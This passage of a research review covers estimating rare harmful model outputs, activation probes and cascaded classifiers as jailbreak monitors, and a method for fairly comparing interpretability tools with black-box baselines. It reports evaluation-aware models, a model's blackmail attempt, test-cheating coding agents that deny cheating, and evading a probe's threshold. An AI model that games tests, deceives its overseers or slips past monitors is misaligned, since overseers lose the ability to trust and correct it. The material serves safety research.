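When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one- and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. So the choice depends partly on which error is worse. A developer who wants to rule out a disaster might prefer overestimates, although an estimator that always overestimates can make a safe model look dangerous. The new method depends on how well it fits a distribution of typical activations, and a poor fit led to some severe underestimates.

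### Estimating without any samples

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks and a more ambitious aim. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates the aim with an output that occurs only when three independent conditions hold at once. If each condition has a probability of one in a million, the output has a probability of $10^{-18}$. Someone who sees only the output learns nothing until all three conditions coincide, which would take about $10^{18}$ samples. If the conditions are visible inside the network, a researcher can estimate each probability from a million samples and multiply the results, using 3 million samples in all.

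A talk on this work, *Low probability estimation*, describes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an algorithm using a network's structure should be able to estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can.

The main result so far concerns untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a known bell-shaped distribution of inputs and calculate how it changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. They track the mean and covariance of the activations through to the output, along with higher-order cumulants, which describe departures from a bell curve.

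For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, the best of the algorithms provably reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a small enough $\varepsilon$. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the algorithms beat sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and their advantage grew as the event became rarer.

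This is the clearest case in which rarity increases the value of reading weights, but it is far from applying to language models. The compute needed to read weights grows faster with depth than the compute needed for sampling, training gives weights structure that random ones lack, and nobody can write the distribution of user requests as a formula. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. That plan would also require a mathematical definition of a good outcome.

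### Rare replies to a single prompt

Angell and colleagues estimate how often one fixed prompt leads an ordinary language model to give a harmful reply. They also use importance sampling, but they search over replies. They steer the model away from refusing, sample replies from the steered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. Heavy steering produces more harmful replies, but the original model may almost never write those replies, which makes the estimate vary widely. To limit this, they blend the steered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

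The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The formula needs a model that misbehaves more often, and it doesn't matter how an investigator gets one. But the comparison doesn't include a baseline that gets one without steering. Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives, and suggest that future methods might need only prefill and the probabilities of output tokens. If a jailbreak prompt worked as well, the reduction in samples would not depend on activations. An investigator would still need token probabilities, which many interfaces don't provide for supplied text.

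Liu and colleagues compared activations with an output score more directly. Their method generates thousands of replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished replies into groups. It copies replies from groups with few, drops some from groups with many, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. One version sorted the replies by a classifier's score for the text so far. A hybrid version sorted them first by the model's activations and later by the score, on the theory that activations may reveal a problem before the text does.

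The first test used a small story-writing model and a toxic continuation with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, the best hybrid needed fewer than half as many samples as ordinary sampling to reach the same precision, while sorting by the output score alone needed about 2.6 times as many. A hybrid that used a different layer only matched ordinary sampling, so an investigator has to choose a good layer without knowing the right answer.

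Liu and colleagues also report how far each method's average estimate was from the truth, but this is less informative because they prove that the method is correct on average however it sorts the replies. Differences between the averages are therefore due to chance. The best-looking hybrid's average was 1 per cent off after 40 runs, but its runs varied so much that an error of 26 per cent would not have been unusual. On another prompt, the output score alone came closest for the original event, with an error of 0.6 per cent, while the hybrids were 2 to 14 per cent off.

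They then tested Llama-3.1-8B on jailbreaks, with the layer fixed in advance and 1,024 samples per run. The hybrid's average was more accurate than the output score's in all three categories they highlight. In two of them, harmful replies were not very rare, with probabilities of 2.6 and 3.8 per cent. Ordinary sampling with the same budget would vary there by about 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points from run to run, slightly less than the hybrid did. In the third, illegal goods, the probability was 0.25 per cent and the hybrid varied less than half as much as ordinary sampling would. These figures are rough, with only five runs per category, but they fit the pattern in the other experiments, where the hybrid's advantage over ordinary sampling grows as the event gets rarer.

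### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Even an exact probability for one prompt may be a poor guide to what users will encounter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent with the worst rewording.

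Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk across many prompts without reading any activations. They estimate, for each prompt in a test set, the probability $p$ that it elicits the behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple law. If $\psi(n)$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

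$$\psi(n) \approx c + k \ln n$$

The researchers fit $c$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest prompts and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. For example, suppose the chance of eliciting the behaviour is one in a million for the riskiest prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. A developer who had not observed a single failure could then use the law to predict a chance of about 0.2 per cent for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.7 per cent for the riskiest in 100,000.

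Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. In one setting, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

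Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because computing it takes only one pass through the model. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled replies repeatedly and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In three of the four cases in that test, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50 per cent.

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which is doubtful when users adapt their attacks. *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* also warns that a scaling law fitted across a database of prompts may describe the harmfulness of those prompts more than the model's outputs in any one situation. This matters less to a developer whose prompts come from real traffic than to one who has a model write them.

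The methods need very different access:

| Method | What it estimates | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Any probability that is not too small | Outputs |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Share of inputs that produce a given token | Gradients and the exact probability of each input |
| Activation splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Share of inputs that produce a given token | Final-layer activations and the unembedding matrix |
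| Cumulant propagation (Wu and colleagues) | Average output over random inputs | All weights and a formula for the input distribution |
| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Chance of a harmful reply to one prompt | Weights and token probabilities |
| Hybrid weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Chance of a harmful reply to one prompt | Activations during generation |
| Extreme-value forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Highest risk among many prompts | Token probabilities or repeated samples |

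Forecasting and internals methods can also work together. Angell and colleagues divided 7,725 reworded requests into a test set and a larger "deployment" set, estimated each request's risk by steering, and accurately forecast the worst risks in the deployment set from the test set. Using activations lets each estimate take less compute, but the forecast from tested to untested prompts uses only the estimates.

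### Triggers that testers cannot build

All of these methods assume that the dangerous situation can occur among the inputs. A model that does harm only when given proof that the opportunity is real may never receive that proof in testing, no matter how many prompts testers write or sample. For such cases, Marks proposes triggering the behaviour artificially, an idea he credits to Tim Hua and Andrew Qin.

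Suppose the model misbehaves only when it has an opportunity to escape from the laboratory (A) and the opportunity is not a trap set by testers (B). Testers can write prompts that offer an escape, but these look like traps. They also have plenty of ordinary prompts that are clearly not traps but offer no escape. They have no prompt with both properties, so they start from a prompt with A and steer the activations until the model represents B as well. They can find the direction for B by comparing activations on prompts that look like tests with activations on prompts that don't.

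Activation extrapolation similarly joins parts of different activations into a combination that no sampled input produced. With either method, it is unclear whether any real input would put the model in such a state.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to write type hints, which are notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds, when it was being evaluated but not in deployment. They chose this harmless habit so that they would know how the model behaved when it wasn't being tested. They first trained it on documents saying that it writes type hints only during evaluation, and that a certain cue always means it is being evaluated. They then trained it to write type hints in evaluations. Afterward, the model wrote them more often in evaluation than in deployment.

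The steering vector came from the original model, before it was trained to treat tests differently. Adding the vector made the trained model act as if it were deployed, even with the cue in the prompt. Using the original model matters because such training might also change how a model represents tests. A developer usually has an earlier version to work from.

The simplest baseline is to tell the model in the prompt that it is deployed. But this model had learned from the documents that the cue always means a test, so the prompt would contradict evidence it treats as decisive. Steering can change the model's conclusion without having to outweigh that evidence. The experiment's design therefore favours steering, and the prompt might be enough for a less certain model. Another baseline is to make the test more realistic by removing the cue or replaying real user conversations. In this experiment,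 that would reveal the habit completely, and it lets an investigator confirm that the steered behaviour is right. Steering has an advantage only where no realistic test is possible, and in those cases nobody can check its results this way.

Without such a check, steering results could mislead an investigator either way. Steering might cause bad behaviour by damaging the model, or by suppressing caution along with suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, attempted blackmail only after researchers had removed its directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". A deployed model with no reason to suspect a test can still represent the idea of one, but the altered model could not, so the two might behave differently. Good behaviour under steering is just as ambiguous, because the direction may have missed the representation that the decision depends on.

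Running the same steering on a model known to be harmless, and steering the suspect model in random directions by the same amount, would help rule out damage from the steering. The correction that Angell and colleagues apply to their steered samples does not address this problem. It recovers how likely the original model was to give a reply to the same prompt, and here the model already suspects that prompt. The investigator wants to know how the model would reply to a different prompt, which nobody can write.

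The proposal also needs examples of B on its own. Ordinary traffic supplies these for a model that checks for traps, but none exist for a model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, because no input has ever contained those factors. Investigators would have to use a direction derived from something related, such as correct factorisations of smaller numbers, and hope that the model represents both in the same way.

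## Limits on inference cost and delay

A black-box method may work well but cost too much to run on every request. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, estimates that screening requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25 per cent to the cost of serving them.

A judge model adds compute because it has to read the text again. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads, so a judge with 8 billion parameters does about 16 billion per token. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B does about 16,000, a million times fewer, because it needs only one multiplication and one addition for each of the 8,192 numbers in an activation. Llama does about 140 billion operations per token to produce the activation, but the service already needs those to answer the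 user. A probe that reads all 80 layers adds only about 1.3 million operations per token.

Probes have less of an advantage in delay. A small text classifier can check a prompt while the main model processes it, so the user does not have to wait longer for the first word. But a probe can score each token of a reply as the model produces it, while a separate classifier runs at least one step behind.

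### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They had GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and write user messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They removed ambiguous examples and those that could be classified from a few telltale words. The probes read one middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B. The test data came from six other datasets, including medical transcripts and conversations in which a model uses software tools. GPT-4o labelled these as well, and human annotators mostly agreed with its labels.

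The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the new datasets, similar to medium-sized language models used as monitors. The probes did better than a prompted Llama 3.1 8B and both a prompted and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, but worse than a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

The probes did worse against language models when false alarms had to be rare. With thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 per cent. Even the prompted 8-billion-parameter model beat the probe at that false-alarm rate. Single words could also mislead the probe. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency".

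Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter judge. But McKenzie and colleagues didn't fine-tune any language model on those examples, so the probes had data that their competitors lacked. Their comparison of computation is also slightly biased against the largest judge, because it assumes that the judge rereads the whole conversation inside a new prompt. A service that stores its intermediate results could add the question to the end of the original conversation, and the model would then process only the question. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that adding such a question takes about 3 per cent of the main model's computation, which is far more than a plain probe uses but much less than a second full reading.

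### Long inputs to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google DeepMind built to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained them on short prompts, but a user can give Gemini an input of about a million tokens. If a probe averages its scores over every token, a 100-token request inside a 900,000-token codebase supplies one in every 9,000 of the averaged scores. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, so it dilutes the signal less, but it still missed most attacks in long inputs.

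Using the highest-scoring token instead of an average prevents dilution, but one token among a million harmless ones may score high by chance. The team selected a design that takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest of those averages, so a single odd token counts for less.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged | Weighted error on all tests |
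|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Probe using highest-scoring tokens (20 heads) | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Selected probe, highest window average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
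| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but it raised training compute 22-fold. The new designs therefore save compute during training, while both kinds of probe take almost the same compute to run.

According to a caption in the paper, the probes perform better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The saving is plausible, but in the paper's own results the selected probe has a higher weighted error than either Flash or Pro. That ranking depends on the weights, which are 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on an innocent security question. When the team reduced the weight of a missed attack from 5 to 1, the selected probe had the lowest error of the three, at 0.88 per cent, compared with 0.94 for Pro and 1.32 for Flash.

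Part of that reversal arises because the team chose a new threshold for the probe to suit the new weights but kept the language models' yes-or-no answers the same. A fairer baseline would have the language model give a probability, as McKenzie and colleagues' judges did, so that the team could adjust its threshold too.

### Sending doubtful cases to a judge

A cascade runs a cheap detector on everything and refers only some cases to an expensive one. Suppose a judge costs 1 unit per request, a probe costs 0.0001, and the probe refers 8 per cent of requests. The average cost is

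$$0.0001 + 0.08 \times 1 = 0.0801$$

The cascade therefore costs about one-twelfth as much as running the judge on everything, rather than one ten-thousandth. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the judge. A probe accurate enough to halve the referrals would halve the average cost, while a probe that cost ten times as much would raise it by only about 1 per cent.

The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* sends a request to Flash when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8 per cent in one place and about 3 per cent in another, but the saving is large either way. The cascade also had a lower error than Flash alone, though this gain is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

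A cascade can in principle outperform its judge when the probe and the judge make different mistakes, because the probe may clear harmless requests that the judge would have flagged. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found this in some of their cascades. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, averaging the two scores on referred cases also helped. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge did as well when it received only the 40 per cent of conversations where the probe was least certain as when it judged every conversation without the probe.

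To choose which cases to refer, a developer can compare the expected cost of deciding now with the expected cost of asking the judge. Let $q$ be the probability that a request is harmful, given the probe's score. Let $M$ be the cost of missing an attack, $F$ the cost of blocking a harmless request and $c$ the price of the judge. If the judge misses a fraction $m$ of attacks and blocks a fraction $f$ of harmless requests, referral is worthwhile when

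$$c + q\,m\,M + (1-q)\,f\,F \;<\; \min\bigl(qM,\ (1-q)F\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is the cost of the better immediate choice, clearing the request or blocking it. Suppose the judge costs 1 unit, blocking a harmless request costs 100 and missing an attack costs 10,000. If the judge misses 10 per cent of attacks and blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests, the developer should refer every request whose probability of harm is between about 0.02 and 9 per cent. The band lies far below 50 per cent because a missed attack costs so much more than a false alarm. (The example assumes that the judge is equally accurate at every probe score, but it probably makes more mistakes on the doubtful cases.)

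Probe scores are often poor estimates of probability, so the Gemini team set the thresholds using labelled validation data. Their procedure starts by sending every request to the judge and sorting the requests by probe score. At each step, it then lets the probe either clear the lowest-scoring remaining requests or block the highest-scoring ones, whichever adds less error per judge call saved. A developer can stop when the cost fits the budget, or at the point with the lowest error.

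McKenzie and colleagues used a simpler rule, sending the judge the conversations whose scores were closest to the median. This suited their test sets, where half the conversations were high-stakes. In real traffic with few harmful requests, the median request is plainly harmless, so the rule would send the judge easy cases instead of uncertain ones.

The lower threshold also limits how many attacks the whole system can catch. If the probe clears 10 per cent of attacks, the system can catch no more than 90 per cent, even with a perfect judge. An attacker who learns to keep the probe's score below the threshold avoids the judge entirely.

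*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) builds a cascade into the probe itself. The classifier starts as a linear probe and adds terms for interactions between two activation values, then three, and so on, stopping once its confidence is high enough. It performed about as well as the full classifier while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than a linear probe. This could help a service that can't run a judge. If the cascade includes a judge, the computation saved inside the probe is negligible, and the extra terms are useful mainly if they reduce referrals to the judge.

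### Anthropic's cascade in production

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement, in which a linear probe on every layer of the guarded model scores the exchange as the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is weighted 55 per cent to the probe and 45 per cent to the classifier. The probe has no higher threshold at which it can block an exchange by itself.

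Training the probe was difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling them harmless. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted the loss towards the positions where the probe was most confident of harm. The harmless opening then has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm gets a heavy penalty.

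For a month starting in December 2025, the new system scored production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of that traffic to the text classifier. The table compares this system with three that use only text classifiers. An attack counts as a serious jailbreak if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

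| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade of a probe and a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

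Anthropic puts the overhead of the final system at roughly 1 per cent of the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The overhead fell more than 40-fold from that of the single exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only about an eight-fold reduction. The rest came from using a cascade, newer models and a more efficient pipeline.

The cascade formula reproduces the eight-fold reduction in compute. In the text-only cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and referred about 10 per cent of traffic to it, so the average per input was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the large classifier's compute. With the probe, the average is about 0.055. Most of the reduction comes from no longer running a text classifier on all traffic, and the rest comes from referring less traffic to the large classifier.

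The jailbreak counts don't show that the probe made the system safer. At the text-only cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about an even chance of finding one or none. The system with the probe also refused slightly more traffic than the text-only cascade did.

### Whether a small text classifier would do as well

Anthropic's text-only cascade had a fairly expensive first stage. If a text classifier cost only 0.006 units and had the same 8 per cent referral rate, the average cost would be 0.086 units, compared with 0.080 for a probe. The probe would save so little that it would have to be more accurate to be worth using.

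Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this most directly, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts to train detectors for requests about biological weapons. Their four smallest text classifiers used about 0.6, 2, 9 and 25 per cent as much compute as the main model. A probe that took the highest running average of its token scores used about 0.1 per cent. (The probe's figure is illustrative because the real one is confidential.) It performed better than the 2 per cent classifier and worse than the 9 per cent one. It probably did this well with so little compute because it uses a much larger model's representation of the text. Probe design also mattered, as a probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier.

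The researchers also retrained only the last layer of the main model as a classifier. This classifier used about 4 per cent of the main model's compute and performed about as well as the one that used 25 per cent. They caution that longer training could have improved the small text classifiers, and that nobody had attacked the probes directly.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran a similar comparison on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak models, with every detector set to refuse 0.1 per cent of a collection of ordinary chats. The probe stopped more attacks than the small text classifier and almost as many as the one based on Haiku 4.5. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's worked better than averaging those of the two text classifiers, even though running both text classifiers takes about a third more compute. The probe also ranked the exchanges less like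 the Haiku classifier than the small text classifier did, which suggests that the probe was using different information.

This is the best evidence that a probe can improve detection without raising costs, but it has weaknesses. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the test data, although equal weights did nearly as well. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The researchers also didn't test a text classifier from a different model family, which might have made different mistakes from the Haiku classifier.

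Compared with the strongest judges, probes have mainly shown similar detection with less computation. McKenzie and colleagues found that cascades of a probe and a judge beat either one alone for every judge except the best, the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. With that judge, the cascade performed nearly as well as the judge alone and used a fraction of the computation.

Probes also need upkeep that text classifiers mostly avoid. A text classifier can guard any model, but each new model needs its own probe because its activations are different. Fitting a probe took McKenzie and colleagues at most two hours on a single graphics processor once they had stored the activations, but choosing the design and testing it again may take longer. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction to classify the message just before the point where the probe reads the activations.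 On kinds of attack missing from the training data, this raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points. The gain was clear on Llama and Gemma models but small on a Qwen model, and the best wording depended on both the model and the type of probe.

Only someone who runs the monitored model gets its activations without extra computation. A customer or outside auditor who sees only the text of conversations would have to run that text through an open model before using a probe. With Llama 3.3 70B, that would take nearly nine times as much computation as running an 8-billion-parameter judge.

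## How to check a task before claiming an advantage for internals

Marks worries that a finding about a model's internals may be an illusion, or may be true but useless. His example of an illusion is the saliency map, a picture meant to show which parts of an image led a classifier to its decision. Researchers found that the maps look just as convincing for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Marks therefore recommends validating a method by using it to solve a problem that nobody else can solve, even a toy problem, in a fair comparison with methods that don't use interpretability. An illusory finding should fail this test, and one that passes has at least one use.

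A fair comparison between internals and black-box methods takes seven steps. The steps that take the least work come first because they often make the rest unnecessary. Research that fails the check may still be good science, and Orgad and colleagues make the same allowance for exploratory work.

### An invented example

The company, agent and results in this example are invented. A company uses a coding agent to fix bugs and accepts any patch that passes the tests. Some patches pass by calling a helper function that returns stored answers for the tests' inputs and nonsense for anything else. Running one of these patches on new inputs exposes the cheating, but the company also wants to find out whether the agent knew about it.

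To create cases with a known answer, the company writes 800 such helpers, hides their code and trains two copies of the agent on documentation for them. For each helper, a coin toss decides which copy gets documentation describing the helper as returning stored answers and which gets documentation describing it as an ordinary cache. After confirming that each copy has learned its documentation, the company trains both copies to use the helpers and to deny that any patch cheats.

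The company uses 200 helpers to develop methods and 600 to test them. For each test helper, an investigator sees one patch from a randomly chosen copy and judges whether that copy knew. The patches look alike, so reading them gives 50 per cent accuracy. The best black-box method reaches 75 per cent, and an investigator who also gets an activation oracle's answers reaches 79 per cent.

### 1. State the decision the result should improve

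Marks asks for a goal that doesn't mention interpretability. "Make the model more honest" qualifies, but "find the circuit for honesty" doesn't, because only an interpretability method could achieve it. Orgad and colleagues define an action as a decision that people make only because of a finding. They rate work by how precisely it specifies the action (concreteness) and how well somebody has tested that the action helps (validation). A remark that a result "could inform safety research" rates low on both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion to their paper, advises researchers to start with a problem instead of a method.

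A concrete goal for the company is to retrain the agent and recheck its old patches if it knew it was cheating, and to correct the documentation if it didn't. "Understand how the agent represents cheating" would be too vague. This step has gone wrong if both answers lead to the same action. For example, if the company would retrain the agent after any cheating patch, it only has to run patches on new inputs, and the oracle adds nothing.

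The decision also determines which labels to use. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, studied a real coding agent that could cheat by editing its tests. Monitors that read the agent's internal states and were trained on successful cheats had AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650 at recognising attempts, so some were much worse than chance. Monitors trained on attempts scored at least 0.962. A developer who wants to discourage attempts needs labels for attempts, whether or not they worked. Neither kind of label would help the invented company, because both describe the finished code and not what the agent knew.

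### 2. Name the obstruction and try to remove it

The obstruction here is that the agent denies cheating and its patches don't reveal what it knew. The agent resembles the code-writing model that Marks describes in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. The company should spend a fixed amount of time trying to overcome the obstruction by ordinary means.

The easiest remedy is to ask better questions. The company could ask the agent what its patch will return for an input that the tests don't use. A copy that has information about the stored answers should predict a nonsensical output, and nobody has trained it to hide that prediction. If this question gives 98 per cent accuracy, there is no obstruction and the check ends with a result against internals. If accuracy is still 75 per cent after a serious attempt, internals methods may help.

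The other remedy is more data. Suppose the company fine-tunes the agent to answer honestly about the 200 development helpers, then asks it about the others. If 200 more labelled helpers would raise accuracy from 75 to 79 per cent, the obstacle is a shortage of labels, and the oracle provides about the same benefit as those 200 extra labels.

Marks warns that a model under pressure may also confess to things it doesn't believe. The company can detect this by giving the same prompt to the copy that read about an ordinary cache, which has nothing to confess. If both copies confess, the prompt is no use for telling them apart.

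This step has gone wrong if the obstacle exists only because the researchers banned the obvious remedy. Marks accepts such a ban in a fair fight, where every method works under the same restrictions. In a no-holds-barred contest, competitors may also collect new data, and he concedes that SHIFT would then lose on the professor and nurse task. Researchers who claim an advantage should therefore state which kind of contest their method won.

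### 3. Build the baselines from weakest to strongest

Testing a whole series of baselines shows where the edge shrinks. The company's results might look like this:

| Black-box method (invented results) | Accuracy | Lead of the investigator with the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the patch cheats | 50% | 29 points |
| Prefill an admission | 61% | 18 points |
| Ask in a hundred wordings and combine the answers | 68% | 11 points |
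| Ask for the output on new inputs | 70% | 9 points |
| Fine-tune for honesty on 200 helpers, then ask | 75% | 4 points |

A paper that reported only the first row would show a 29-point lead, most of it due to the elicitation confounder. Marks adds that a method has to beat the best existing baseline, not just the best one its inventors know of. Someone who expects the internals method to lose would be a good choice to build the baselines.

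In the HACKTRACE study, the apparent advantage of internals depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues computed AUROC separately within each programming problem, so that a detector couldn't score well just by recognising problems that invite cheating. The best single readout of activations scored 0.987, and a simple classifier using 22 features of the finished code and tests scored 0.985. Asking the model Qwen3-8B with an untuned prompt scored only 0.785, so using that as the sole baseline would suggest a large advantage for internals.

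When the agent couldn't edit its tests, a version of that classifier with only 15 features of the code's structure scored 0.500, exactly chance. Adding seven features based on the literal inputs and outputs in the visible tests raised this to 0.973. Combining all 22 features with the activation readouts gave 0.997 over all problems, so the readouts did add something. But GPT-5.4 assigned most of the labels by reading the problem, the files and the test results, without access to activations. The experiment therefore can't show that activations reveal cheating that a strong reader of text would miss.

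Equal effort also means tuning the internals tool properly. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an oracle that scored 50 per cent at detecting flattery because it nearly always answered "no". When the researchers compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead, it had an AUROC of 0.83. In another test, an oracle had to explain why a model was about to backtrack. It averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it received one activation and 2.10, above the black-box baseline, when it received the last 50.

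The order of the options can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed and averages the results. A black-box judge should also be asked in both orders and its results averaged.

This step has probably gone wrong if researchers tried thirty versions of the tool but only one version of the prompt, or if they tuned the tool on the test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of AuditBench's 56 models. SAE features helped expose a bias against AI regulation in one of those 12, so tuning may have contributed to that success.

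### 4. Match queries, labels, compute and auditor time

An unequal budget can create an advantage by itself. If the oracle answers 50 questions about each patch, the black-box investigator should get to ask the agent 50 more questions. If a probe learns from 200 labelled helpers, fine-tuning should use the same 200. If training the oracle takes ten GPU hours, the baseline should get ten for sampling or fine-tuning. Both investigators should also have the same amount of time to read their results.

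Existing benchmarks match some of these budgets. Zhong and colleagues matched the labelled answers. Sheshadri and colleagues limited how much each auditing agent could write but not how much its tools could return, and some of those tools call another language model many times.

Measuring accuracy at several question budgets helps show what the oracle adds. If the black-box investigator reaches the oracle's 79 per cent accuracy after twice as many questions, the oracle reduces the number of questions needed but doesn't reveal anything that asking can't. It may still be worthwhile if questions are expensive. If the black-box investigator levels off at 75 per cent however many questions it asks, the case for the oracle is much stronger. The comparison has gone wrong if the oracle's advantage disappears once the black-box investigator gets the compute that went into building the oracle.

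### How many cases the comparison needs

A lead of four points is easy to get by luck. The number of cases needed to detect a true difference $d$ in accuracy, with 80 per cent power in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{d^2}$$

Power is the chance that the test detects a difference that really exists. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The value of $v$ depends on the design. If each method judges its own separate set of cases, then $v = p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. For 75 and 79 per cent,

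$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1875 + 0.1659)}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}730$$

Each method therefore needs about 1,730 independent cases, or 3,460 in all.

Testing both methods on the same cases can greatly reduce this number, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Then $v = q - d^2$, where $q$ is the share of cases that exactly one method gets right. Suppose the oracle corrects the black-box verdict in 8 per cent of cases and spoils it in 4 per cent. Then $q$ is 0.12 and about 580 cases are needed, so the company's 600 helpers are just enough. If the two methods made unrelated errors, $q$ would be about 0.36, and the company would again need about 1,730 cases, although both methods could use the same ones. McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that exactly one method gets right, is the usual way to analyse paired results.

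The company needs more helpers if it tests many tools. With ten tools and no real effect, the chance that at least one appears to work at the 5 per cent level is about 40 per cent if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so the company would need about 985 helpers instead of 580.

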